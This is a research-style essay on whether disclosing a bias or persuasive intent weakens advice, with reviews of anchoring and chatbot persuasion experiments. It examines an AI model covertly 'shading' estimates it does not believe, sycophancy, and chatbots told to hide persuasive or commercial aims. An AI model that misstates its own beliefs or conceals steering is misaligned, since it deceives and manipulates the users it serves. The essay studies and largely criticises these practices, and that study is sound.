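Knowing only the direction of a bias seems to help little. In an unpublished experiment by Cain and Moore, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the figure came from someone who wanted an artificially high answer, and others that its source wanted a low one, that it was random, or that its source might have had a motive. None of these warnings had a detectable effect, although with about 14 students per combination the experiment could have missed a large one. Cain also cites a mock trial in which the plaintiff's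 lawyer suggested damages of either $15–50 million or $50–150 million. The median awards were $15 million and $50 million, even though jurors presumably knew what the lawyer wanted and the judge had told them that the lawyers' recommendations were not evidence.

Later experiments on conflicts of interest had mixed results. In a direct replication of the house-price task, advisers again exaggerated more after disclosure, but disclosure had little or no effect on how much listeners discounted their advice. In other experiments, disclosure made advice less biased. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these experiments made it unrealistically obvious that advisers were lying. In one, advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, and feedback exposed the many who gave figures outside it. In another, listeners could punish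 bad advice automatically. In practice, a patient usually can't tell whether a doctor's advice was biased, and the doctor may not know either.

This objection is fair for doctors, but it applies less well to shading. An assistant that believes 200 and says 300 is deliberately stating a number it does not believe, and full disclosure makes this plain. Cain and Banker contrast a warning that your doctor might be biased with a warning that your doctor lies to you. Disclosing shading is closer to the second warning, so users may well discount the assistant's number more than the estimators did.

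People who are warned of a bias may also discount unbiased advice. In six experiments with 1,766 people, Sah and Feiler (2020) found that disclosing a conflict of interest lowered trust in honest advisers, even when the advice was good and listeners had all the information they needed to judge it. Trust fell even when the advice went against the adviser's own interest. Similarly, people in Li's experiments who learned that an AI misjudged its own confidence trusted its answers less.

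People sometimes follow advice they have stopped trusting. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain report in *The Burden of Disclosure* that disclosing an interest can increase the pressure to comply, because listeners feel obliged to satisfy the interest the adviser has revealed. Refusing can also look like an accusation. Cain and Banker note that people comply less when they can decline out of the adviser's sight. This pressure is probably weaker with an AI assistant, because a user can close the chat window and ignore the advice without offending anyone.

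### A slant that users already expect

Users may also correct for a bias that nobody has disclosed, if they have met it often enough. Sycophancy, an AI's tendency to side with or flatter the user, is a likely example. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to divide money between savings and a fund, or how much to give a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or first talked to an AI for about three minutes.

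Chatting with the AI brought people with opposite leanings closer together, even though the AI was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Without a chat, the average gap between the two sides' decisions was 1.03 standard deviations, and the chat reduced it by 0.22, or about a fifth. Of the 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the chat to widen the gap. When the AI was instructed to help people feel confident in their leaning, 77% of the considerations it raised supported that leaning, and the gap shrank by only 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no change.

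Conlon and Schwardmann explain this with the same model that predicts the effect of vague disclosures. Let β be the AI's actual slant towards each user's leaning, b the slant users expect and subtract, w the weight they give to what remains, and D the gap between two users' first guesses. Advice changes the gap by

w[2(β − b) − D]

Suppose one organiser expects 100 visitors, another expects 300, and the AI's actual estimate is 200. Both expect the AI to slant the figure it gives them by 25 towards their own. They correct for this, then move 40% of the way from their own figure to the corrected one. If the AI does slant by 25, it gives them 175 and 225. Both correct this to 200 and plan for 140 and 260, so the gap between them falls from 200 to 120. If it slants by 50, it gives them 150 and 250, which they correct to only 175 and 225. They then plan for 130 and 270, and the gap falls only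 to 140, because the unexpected part of the slant is the only part that affects their plans.

A corrective shading is a slant away from the user's first guess, so the same reasoning applies in the opposite direction. Users would subtract the correction they expected and react only to the rest. Disclosing the correction's size in advance would let them subtract all of it, so none of its effect would remain. The coin and house experiments suggest that much more of the effect would remain, because listeners in those experiments did not know how much to subtract.

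The experiment fits this model but does not show that anyone subtracted anything. No group learned that the AI was sycophantic. Even the ordinary version of the AI raised many opposing considerations, so people who took them at face value could have moved towards the middle, and they would have moved less when the AI raised fewer. Conlon and Schwardmann also point out that people who use AI at least weekly converged more, as they would if they had learned from experience what to subtract. But these people also found the conversations more useful, so they may have given the advice more weight.

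The more sycophantic AI moved people further toward their leanings. This is evidence against the common worry that obvious flattery provokes reactance, which should have moved them away. About 10% of the researchers had predicted such a backlash.

People can also form reliable expectations only about behavior that is fairly stable. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 102 other models, every model raised more supporting than opposing considerations, and the average had shown no clear trend since 2024. Users could therefore learn roughly how much sycophancy to expect. A correction that varied with the user and the question would be much harder to learn without a disclosure each time.

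### Warnings against anchoring

Users who are told about a correction also learn that their own judgment is off. A good test of how people respond to such news is anchoring, the pull of a number on a later estimate even when the number is irrelevant. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number that came up. People who saw a low number then gave much lower estimates of the percentage than people who saw a high one.

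Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, tried to prevent anchoring by warning people about it. In their largest experiment, 408 students who knew little about the subject estimated how many doctors the local phone book listed. Most of them first copied down a high ID number and judged whether it was above or below the number of doctors. Some read a warning beforehand that a number in their heads could raise their answers and that they should be careful to avoid this. Others read the same warning later, or a false warning that large numbers lower people's answers.

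| What the students saw | Average estimate | Share retained |
|---|---|---|
| No ID number | 219 | |
| ID number, no warning yet | 745 | 100% |
| General warning that numbers raise answers | 487 | 51% |
| Warning that named the ID number | 539 | 61% |
| The same warning, after copying the number | 501 | 54% |
| False warning that large numbers lower answers | 641 | 80% |

The last column treats the anchor as the intervention and the warning as its disclosure. The 745 comes from about 45 students who gave an estimate before reading any warning, so the shares are only approximate. These students lowered their answers after the warning, but their final estimate, like those of the other anchored groups, was still significantly above that of students who saw no number. The anchored groups' final estimates did not differ significantly from one another in pairwise tests.

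Students who read the false warning gave higher estimates than students who read the true warnings, and the difference was statistically significant. They seem to have adjusted in the direction the warning implied, even though it was the wrong one. This fits an account of correction by the psychologists Richard Petty and Duane Wegener, which Wilson and colleagues draw on. In that account, people can't observe a bias in their own minds, so they correct for it according to their own theory of what it does.

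People correct too little, as these students did, when their theory understates the bias, and too much when it overstates the bias. If an anchor raises someone's estimate by 50 but they believe it added 100, they will subtract 100 and end up 50 too low. Nobody in the experiment overcorrected, because the anchor's effect was large and the students thought it was small. Overcorrection is more likely when the bias is slight or absent. In Sah and Feiler's experiments, honest advisers lost trust this way because listeners discounted advice that had nothing wrong with it.

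### The bias blind spot

A warning may fail because people think the bias affects others more than it affects them. Emily Pronin and colleagues later named this tendency the bias blind spot. Wilson and colleagues had already found signs of it when they asked students how much the ID number had influenced them and others. On a scale where 5 meant no effect, students rated the influence on themselves at 5.23 and on others at 5.53, a small but statistically significant difference. Students who said the number had not affected them at all still gave an average estimate of 365, well above the 219 given by those who never saw it.

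The kind of warning affected how susceptible students thought other people were to the bias, but not how susceptible they thought they were themselves. Students who read the warning late, after comparing the ID number with the number of doctors, rated others' susceptibility at about 6, but rated their own no higher than students in the other groups rated theirs.

Trying harder did not help either. In a smaller experiment, Wilson and colleagues offered some students a prize for the most accurate answer to the question about doctors, and offered others a prize that depended on a different question. The anchor influenced both groups equally, although the first group thought it had influenced them less than it influenced other people.

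People may misjudge the influence of AI in a similar way. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to rate four Amazon products. Participants rated each product after reading its description. They then read an AI summary of customer reviews and a set of four reviews, in either order, and rated the product again after each. Finally, they ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by how helpful each had been. They ranked the summary above the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it had changed their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28%.

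This suggests that people follow AI summaries more than they realise, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. A low rank means only that people found the summary less helpful than another source. The order of the sources also matters. If a negative summary comes first and lowers someone's rating, the negative reviews that follow have less room to lower it further, even if that person finds them more convincing. In about two thirds of cases, people gave the higher rank to the source that had changed their rating more.

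The blind spot can both help and weaken an announced correction. Users who think the assistant's number has little effect on them will see little need to discount it, which helps the correction keep its effect. But they may also decide that only other people have the bias being corrected. The organiser, for example, might agree that most people underuse advice and still give the assistant's estimate a weight of 0.4.

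### Can a warning replace the correction?

The assistant could leave its estimate unchanged and warn the user about the bias. In the organiser's case, it would say 200 and add that people usually move too little towards good advice. If the warning closed half the gap between her weight of 0.4 and the proper 0.8, about as much as the best warning did in Wilson's experiment, she would plan for 160. The warning would then produce half the improvement that undisclosed shading would have produced.

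Announcing a shaded estimate of 300 gives her the same warning, but she also has to work out how much to subtract. With her new weight of 0.6, she would plan for 160 if she subtracted the full 100, 190 if she subtracted half of it, and 220 if she subtracted nothing. The shading could bring her closer to 180, but only if she happened to subtract the right amount. The plain estimate is also safer because she will not plan for more than 200 however much she trusts it, whereas she could plan for as much as 300 if she were given the shaded one.

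An estimate of half may be too pessimistic when the bias is towards one's own first guess. *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* (Epley and Gilovich, 2005) distinguishes anchors that people generate themselves from anchors that others supply. For example, someone asked when vodka freezes may start from the freezing point of water, know that this is too high, and adjust downwards. Warnings made people adjust further from self-generated anchors but not from supplied ones. However, the relevant experiment had only 48 participants, and the organiser's guess differs from the freezing point of water in an important way, because she believes her guess is right.

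Wilson's warnings also didn't tell the students how large the bias was, which was what they most needed to know. An assistant could tell the organiser that people who expect 100 and hear 200 tend to settle on 140, when the evidence supports 180. This warning includes the recommended answer, so she only has to judge whether the evidence for 180 is good, without guessing how biased she is.

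## Chatbots that reveal what they are trying to do

An AI assistant can also correct a belief by arguing against it. If a user is sure that a tax cut will pay for itself, the assistant can ask why and answer each reason with evidence. The user sees every argument, so there is no hidden adjustment for them to discount. But the user may not know that the developer instructed the assistant to change their mind.

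Persuasion knowledge is a person's awareness that someone is trying to persuade them and how. Marian Friestad and Peter Wright set out the idea in the Journal of Consumer Research in 1994. A shopper who realises that a salesperson's compliment is a sales technique stops taking it as sincere, and may start looking for flaws in the rest of the pitch. On this theory, disclosing a purpose should weaken persuasion unless the listener had already guessed it. Disclosing that the speaker is an AI should have much less effect, because it doesn't tell the listener whether the advice is slanted or in which direction.

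### One chatbot, three disclosures

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested both kinds of disclosure in one experiment. In late July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI about it for two to six rounds, and rated it again. The researchers chose 60 proposals on which chatbots had shifted opinions strongly in an earlier British study, because a disclosure can only reduce an effect that exists. The survey presented the chat as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. The researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade participants with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that goal.

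A third of the participants saw no disclosure. Another third saw a card stating that they were about to talk to an AI chatbot and not a person. They had to stay on that page for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the message throughout the chat. The remaining third saw the same card, but it also stated that the chatbot would try to change their opinion, which position it would argue for, and what methods it would use, and it quoted the first part of the chatbot's instructions. The server that ran the chatbot had no information about who had seen which card, so the chatbot could not adapt to the disclosure.

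The first row of the table gives the average change in attitude. The other rows give the study's estimates, on scales from 1 to 7, for someone who started out neutral.

| | No disclosure | AI label | AI label and intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the policy (points out of 100) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Awareness of being persuaded | 4.63 | 4.49 | 5.20 |
| Arguing against the chatbot in one's head | 3.45 | 3.60 | 4.09 |
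| Feeling that the chatbot was manipulative | 2.57 | 2.62 | 3.23 |
| Anger | 1.72 | 1.74 | 1.87 |
| Finding the campaign's approach acceptable | 4.85 | 4.80 | 4.46 |
| Wanting to penalise the organisation behind it | 3.49 | 3.45 | 3.81 |

The label had no detectable effect on persuasion, and the experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Disclosing the chatbot's intent halved the shift. The estimated shift was smaller for all 60 policies, but the statistical method pulls the estimates towards their average, so they agree more closely than the raw results would.

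People who knew the chatbot's purpose mostly responded by thinking harder. They argued back more, and 15.5% wrote something like "I disagree" or "not convinced" in the chat, compared with about 7% in the other two groups. They also sent slightly more messages, so leaving early does not explain why the effect shrank. Anger stayed near the bottom of its scale, and the small difference between the label group and the intent group could be due to chance. Since reactance usually combines anger with negative thoughts, persuasion knowledge seems a better explanation than reactance.

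Participants who saw the intent disclosure were also more likely to call an organisation that used such methods untrustworthy and to want it held to account. The AI label alone had no such effect. AI developers would have reason to worry about this because their users come back, and users who think less of a developer after one announced correction may be less open to the next.

The share retained is 50% (6.3 points out of 12.6). Using the study's adjusted estimate of the loss, it is 46%, with an interval of roughly 27% to 65%. Both figures are approximate because nobody rated a policy twice without chatting in between. If ratings would have risen by 2 points anyway, perhaps because people had given the question more thought, the share would be 41% (4.3 points out of 10.6).

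The loss was probably larger among people who took in the disclosure. Of those who saw it, 79% could recall it afterwards. Assuming that it had no effect on people who could not recall it, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that it cut the shift by 8.6 points among those who could, which would leave about 35% of the effect. In the nudge experiments, too, some people received a notice but did not know about the influence.

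### Why the AI label changed so little

One likely reason is that people already knew what the label disclosed. In the group that saw no label, 98% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 30% remembered seeing a label that had not been there.

That can't be the full explanation, though, because labels also make little difference when readers are unsure who wrote something. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some weren't told who wrote it. Only 31% of the last group guessed that the author was an AI, so the label gave many readers new information, and nearly all who saw it believed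 it. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points, and the rises with the AI label and without any label differed by only 0.1 points (95% interval −1.7 to 2.0). The labelled message therefore kept about 100% of its effect, and a loss of more than a fifth is unlikely.

Older readers were a partial exception, as they responded less well to the AI label than to the human one. Gallegos and colleagues also chose policies that few people hold firm views on. On a more divisive subject, readers might look harder for a reason to dismiss the message, and they could use the fact that an AI wrote it.

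In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot argued with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that they held. Half of the participants were told they were talking to an AI, and the others were told they were talking to an "expert". Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and the description of the partner made no significant difference. However, the word "expert" did not reliably hide that the partner was an AI. In their final comments, 45% of the people who had read it clearly described a human, and 21% suspected an AI.

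Some evidence, however, suggests that chatbots are less persuasive when people think they are talking to an AI. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) states in its full title that they do so "not because of but despite being perceived as AI". According to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, the experiment had 554 participants, whose belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories fell further when they thought their partner was human. Several earlier experiments covered in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) also found that people rated arguments or their source lower once they knew an AI was involved. These lower ratings don't necessarily mean that people were less persuaded. In one of those experiments, people thought an AI adviser was less competent but were just as willing to use its advice.

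European law now requires the kind of disclosure that had the least effect, which is telling people that they are talking to an AI. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has placed this duty on chatbot providers since 2 August 2026. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Providers are exempt if the AI is obvious to a reasonably informed person, but the European Commission's guidelines interpret this exception narrowly, according to William Fry, another law firm. SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026) describes the aim as helping people to recognise AI and so reducing the risk of deception and manipulation.

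Rauchfleisch and Jungherr modelled their label on the disclosure duty in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act and used the European Commission's own badge, but the label did not reduce persuasion. Article 50 does not require a provider to disclose what a chatbot is trying to achieve, what instructions it has or who benefits, although the Act separately bans some manipulative systems. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point to the EU's rules on political advertising as a better model. Those rules, which don't cover chatbots, require advertisers to name the sponsor and, if they used personal data to target someone, to explain how.

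The notice required by Article 50 should therefore barely weaken the effect of an assistant's corrections to its users' biases, but users learn nothing about the corrections from it.

### What else the intent disclosure revealed

The halving does not show what a stated purpose does by itself, because the card also revealed that the chatbot had instructions to hide its goal, which it then did. Participants could have been reacting to the goal, to the planned concealment, or to a short note that the chatbot would use facts, data and expert opinions to persuade them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that they measured the combined effect. An assistant that openly announced a correction would not need to disclose any concealment.

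Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found a similar loss of persuasion using warnings that didn't mention concealment. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans chatted with an AI that tried to change their views on housing policy or one of 15 other political questions, such as the minimum wage. Some first read a warning that people can prompt chatbots to persuade or manipulate, and that chatbots may present information selectively. In the second experiment, another group read the same warning and also which way the AI would argue. Across both experiments, the warnings reduced attitude change by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%).

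So a loss of about half doesn't depend on revealing a hidden goal. But these warnings weren't neutral statements of purpose, since they used the word "manipulate" and the more specific one added that the AI would not give a balanced view of the evidence. The share of the effect retained may also be somewhat below the 52% this implies. The AI argued against nearly everyone's starting position, and people who give extreme answers tend to give milder ones when asked again, so some of the movement in both groups may have had nothing to do with the chat.

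Adding the AI's actual instruction to the general warning made no detectable difference. This is a little surprising if people use an AI's purpose to work out which way to discount what it says, but the direction was probably obvious from its first message. People given only the general warning therefore cut their response by about half without learning anything specific about the AI they were talking to. If they would do the same with an accurate correction, general warnings about chatbots would weaken the effect of good advice as well as bad. Orchinik and Rand did not test this, and they name persuasion for good ends as a subject for future work. The warnings did not measurably lower people's trust in AI overall, which is mildly encouraging.

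Some discounting may have been justified. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr took their chatbot's instructions from the earlier British study, in which the same kind of prompt made one model, GPT-4o, more persuasive and less accurate. Fact-checks rated 62% of its claims accurate with that prompt and 78% with others. Learning that a chatbot has such instructions is a good reason to believe it less.

### A shopping assistant that admits to promoting products

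Disclosing a purpose does not always halve the effect. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book from a large catalogue. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books on display as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

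| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored one |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot that promoted sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot that promoted them and hid it | 40.7% |

Compared with the neutral chatbot, the effect was 34.4 points without the warning and labels and 28.7 points with them, so 83% of it remained. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant, and based on the standard errors, the share retained could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 103%. The researchers recruited the warned group a few weeks after the unwarned one, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

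One explanation is that the disclosure did not cover the technique that mattered most. The chatbot praised the sponsored books, but it also gave the other books flat descriptions and caveats, the two habits most closely associated with a sponsored choice. A "Sponsored" label gives readers reason to doubt the praise for that book, but no obvious reason to doubt a lukewarm description of another. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people noticed the labels without recognising the chatbot's recommendations as persuasion. The low stakes may also be part of the explanation, since someone choosing a free novel has no settled opinion to defend and could like a sponsored book as much as any other.

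Few people noticed the steering without a warning. Of those who used the openly promotional chatbot, 22% reported any bias, compared with 15% of those who used the one that hid its promotion.

After the task, participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead. In each group, between 30% and 39% kept the book. The researchers then explained the experiment, named the sponsored books and offered the choice again. In the three groups whose chatbot had promoted books, the proportion keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had created real conviction. That seems too strong, since roughly two thirds of participants had preferred the dollar even before the explanation. Still, people the chatbot had steered valued their books about as much as people who had used the search page.

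Chatbots instructed to hide their promotion toned it down (last row of the table). They tailored their pitch to the reader about half as often and described the other books more fairly. As a result, they persuaded fewer people than the chatbot whose promotion the researchers had announced in advance, by about 15 points. This matters for anyone tempted to conceal a correction, because steering has to be gentle to go unnoticed, and in this case that weakened the effect more than disclosure did.

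### Would a correction for the user's own good lose as much?

These chatbots served a campaign, a sponsor or a researcher who had assigned them a side, and none of them was correcting anyone. An assistant that openly tries to correct a user's mistake, for that user's benefit, might do better or run into the same resistance.

Persuasion knowledge could cause the same loss, because people who know that someone wants to change their mind look for flaws in what they hear, and they can do so whether or not the persuader means well. They also can't easily check a claim of good motives. Campaigners usually believe that their policy would benefit the people they talk to, and the card in the British experiment could truthfully have said so. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that a disclosed purpose is only as reliable as the company that reports it, and they want such statements to be binding and open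 to audit.

Warnings about bias can also weaken accurate corrections. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT talk to 2,144 Americans about an economic claim that they believed and most academic economists reject, such as the claim about tax cuts. ChatGPT was instructed to persuade them while remaining truthful. Some participants first read that its training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. The stronger version of this warning reduced the correction's effect by 28%, and people who had read it argued more with the chatbot. A milder message, which said that such models have biases without saying in whose favour, weakened the correction significantly less. Listeners similarly discount advisers who admit a conflict of interest, although in this study the advice was sound.

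The closest test so far of an openly announced correction found that the announcement weakened its effect only slightly. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had GPT-4 argue against it for three rounds. One group of 132 people read beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them that their belief was not true. Their confidence in the belief fell by 9.1 points out of 100, compared with 10.9 among 333 people who read only that the study was about how humans and AI discuss complicated topics. The researchers estimated that the correction kept 84% of its effect when announced, or about 81% after subtracting from both groups the 1.4-point drop found in another experiment when people chatted about something unrelated.

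Presenting the exchange as a debate, in which each side would try to convince the other, did not weaken the effect either. The effect did weaken when the AI had to persuade people without facts or reasoned argument, with their confidence falling by only 3.8 points. This suggests why an announced correction might still work. A believer who has been put on guard will examine the arguments more closely, but that does little to weaken an argument that is correct and specific.

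The table compares the experiments in which people learned about a chatbot's aim or bias. The intervals for the British campaign experiment and the shopping experiment are rougher than the others because they don't include the uncertainty in the size of the undisclosed effect.

| Experiment | What people learned | Share retained |
|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | It will try to change your opinion and won't admit it | 46% (27% to 65%) |
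| Orchinik and Rand | Chatbots can have instructions to persuade or manipulate | 52% (40% to 63%) |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Its training data favour the other party | 72% (60% to 84%) |
| Salvi and colleagues | It promotes sponsored books | 83% (64% to 103%) |
| Costello and colleagues | It will try to persuade you that your belief is untrue | 84% (49% to 125%) |

How much disclosure weakens a chatbot's effect may depend more on the kind of question than on whether the chatbot is pushing an outsider's agenda or helping people with their own mistakes. In the shopping experiment, people still followed the chatbot even though the sponsor's interest was plain. The two largest losses of effect concern political issues with reasonable arguments on both sides, so anyone who wants a counterargument can find one. People who believe the moon landing was faked have fewer counterarguments left once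 somebody has explained why the flag appeared to wave.

The conspiracy result of 84% is also uncertain. Its interval extends down to 49% and overlaps with the result for the political campaign, so part of the difference could be chance. The announcement was a single sentence that didn't state the size of the expected effect or explain why somebody wanted to change people's beliefs. The same page also described the AI as "neutral and non-judgmental", which may have reassured people that the attempt was fair. The best single guess is that an open correction backed by evidence loses a fifth of its effect, but it could lose half.

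An assistant might avoid much of this problem by not trying to persuade. In another group, Costello and colleagues instructed the AI to provide accurate information about the evidence for and against the theory and to address the participant's own claims in detail, without instructing it to change anyone's mind. Confidence in the theory fell by 11.6 points, slightly more than when the AI was trying to persuade. A developer could publish those instructions in full, and users who read them would find no attempt at persuasion to resist.

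## Whether disclosure makes a correction honest

A correction can keep its full effect after disclosure and still wrong the person it is meant to help. Critics object that corrective interventions are deceptive, manipulative, and paternalistic. These are separate objections, and disclosure answers the first better than the other two.

To deceive someone is to deliberately give them a false belief or keep them in one. When the assistant expects 200 people at the village fair but tells the organiser 300, she plans for 180 instead of 140, so her belief about the fair becomes more accurate. But she also falsely believes that the assistant's estimate is 300. That can matter even if, as a defender of shading might say, she asked about visitors and doesn't care what a computer program believes. She may quote the figure to the council or average it with a colleague's guess, and then it will mislead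 people about the fair too. If the assistant tells her that its real estimate is 200, it no longer deceives her.

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, but Cass Sunstein has proposed that an influence is manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity to reflect and deliberate. Disclosure gives people something to reflect on, but that may not be enough to prevent manipulation. A woman who tells her brother that she will make him feel guilty until he visits their grandmother, and then does so, may still be manipulating him even though she has hidden nothing. Similarly, in the anchoring experiments, an irrelevant number kept roughly half of its effect after a warning. If an assistant displayed 300 in large type and wrote underneath that its real estimate was 200, it would deceive nobody who read both lines, but the 300 would probably still raise some people's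 plans without giving them a good reason to change them.

Paternalism, on the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's widely used definition, is interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, for their own good. A disclosed correction can still be paternalistic, just as seat-belt laws are even though everyone knows about them. It matters whether the person agreed to the correction and can easily refuse it, both of which require knowing about it.

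Whether an easy refusal is enough depends on what autonomy means. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* (Lemken, 2021) describes two uses of the word. In one, people are autonomous if they know their options and feel free to choose among them. In the other, their capacity to deliberate and decide for themselves also matters. A disclosed correction that is easy to refuse satisfies the first but may not satisfy the second, because the assistant has still done part of the deliberating.

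### Four views of publicity

In *Nudge* (2008), Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler adopt the publicity principle from the philosopher John Rawls. Under this principle, a government should not choose a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its citizens. They argue that a government that breaks it fails to respect the people it governs and risks embarrassment if the policy becomes known. They also recommend the principle to private companies.

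An AI developer that secretly shaded estimates could pass this test. It could say that people give good advice too little weight, and that its users end up closer to the truth when the assistant overstates. Many people might accept that defence. But the principle requires only that the developer be willing to give it, and if the developer actually gave it, the organiser would know to subtract something from the 300. A default that works through effort has much the same effect after someone defends it publicly, but shaded advice works as a correction only until someone asks the developer to defend it.

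Rawls's own condition is stricter. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), people choosing the basic principles of their society must assume that everyone will know them, so they can't choose a principle that works only while it is hidden. Rawls was writing about justice, not estimates, but his condition is easy to apply to the fair. If everyone knows that the assistant adds 100, they will understand "300" to mean 200. Similarly, a pub clock that all the regulars know is ten minutes fast doesn't deceive them, but it doesn't get them home earlier either.

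Bovens noticed that a government could satisfy Thaler and Sunstein's principle by announcing a type of intervention without making the individual instances recognisable. For example, it could openly defend the use of subliminal images on television, and viewers would still not know which programmes contained them. Bovens therefore also requires that a watchful person be able to spot each instance and object to it, though the government need not announce every one.

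The cafeteria passes this test because anyone who looks can see that the fruit comes first, but hidden shading fails it because nobody can tell from the number 300 that the assistant has changed it. A developer could try to fix this by having the assistant give its real estimate whenever someone asks. A watchful organiser could then discover the shading, as Bovens requires, but everyone who didn't ask would still be misled. This seems to be a weakness of the test when it is applied to statements, because an organiser who doesn't ask is left with a false belief, unlike a diner who doesn't notice how the food is arranged.

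The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick took the opposite view. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he argues that on utilitarian principles it can be right to do in secret what would be wrong to do openly, and that this opinion should itself be kept fairly secret. Bernard Williams later called the position "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors who believed they knew what was best for the people they ruled. Shading fits Sidgwick's description because it helps the organiser only if she doesn't know about it. But the argument works only if the secret is kept, which is much harder for a company whose assistant talks to millions of people than for one person making a rare exception.

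### Is a general notice enough?

If the developer tells all its users that the assistant may adjust figures to offset common biases, it could argue that "300" is no longer a lie, because users have no right to take it at face value. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, contains similar reasoning about fiction. When a user asks for invented government statistics for a satirical article, the assistant may supply them, because "it's not lying if the user doesn't have a reasonable expectation of truth".

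The organiser's case is different because she asked for an estimate to plan a fair. She can reasonably expect a straight answer even though she once accepted a notice. A doctor might put up a sign in her waiting room telling patients that she sometimes exaggerates risks for their own good. The sign is honest, but her next exaggeration will still mislead patients who have forgotten the sign, and those who remember it can't tell which risks she has exaggerated.

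A general notice makes the developer honest about its policy, but an individual statement is honest only if the user can work out what the assistant believes. A developer could check this by asking a sample of users afterwards what they think the assistant's own estimate was. If most answer 300, the disclosure has failed, however clear its wording.

If the organiser recovers the 200, the correction has little effect left. So if disclosed shading kept 80% of its effect in a trial, that would count against the disclosure, because users would probably have removed only a fifth of the exaggeration on average. Some of the remaining effect might come from anchoring rather than a false belief, but that would raise the complaint about manipulation.

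The same 80% would mean something different for a default or an argument, because both can work without anyone believing something false. Lemken reviewed 61 articles and concluded that disclosed defaults are about as effective as undisclosed ones. Someone who knows everything about a default may still leave it alone because changing it is a nuisance, and someone who knows that an assistant wants to change their mind may still find its evidence convincing. An organiser who hears a plain 200 and an explanation that people underuse advice doesn't need to believe anything false either.

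### Objections to relying on disclosure

The nudge and chatbot experiments showed that many people don't take in notices. An assistant can reduce this problem by putting the disclosure in the same sentence as the estimate, where the user is unlikely to miss it. This works for corrections the assistant makes in conversation, but less well for those built into the order of a list or the wording of a question, because explaining every such choice would make the assistant tiresome to use.

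Disclosure can also become an excuse. The advisers in Cain's experiments exaggerated more after disclosure, and one reason may be moral licensing, in which people feel freer to mislead once they have given a warning. An AI assistant may not feel this, but the people who write its instructions can. A developer that receives complaints can also point to the notice and say that users knew what they were getting. Disclosure should add to an adviser's other duties without replacing any of them, so a developer that announces its corrections still has to show that they improve users' judgments.

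A more basic problem is that the adviser still decides what counts as a bias. The assistant wants the organiser to plan for 180 because it thinks its estimate deserves a weight of 0.8. But she may know that a rival fair is on the same weekend, and so have good reason to give the estimate a weight of only 0.4. Her 140 would then be right, and the correction would introduce an error. Telling her that the assistant added 100 would not reveal the error. She would also need to know why the assistant thought she was wrong, so that she could mention the other fair.

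When a correction concerns values, there may be no fact that settles whether the person is biased. Someone who spends now instead of saving may be weak-willed, or may care more about the present. OpenAI said in March 2026 that it doesn't want its models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". An assistant that decided which of its users' preferences were biases would be doing something similar on a smaller scale.

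Asking people later whether they are glad of the correction may not settle this, because their approval could be partly a product of the correction. Lemken cites experiments in which the effect of a default persisted after the original conditions returned, and concludes that defaults shape what people prefer as well as what they choose. A diner who gets used to a thicker dessert, for example, may come to like it. Lemken also points out that the old arrangement has shaped people's preferences too, so low approval of a new default doesn't show that it is bad for them.

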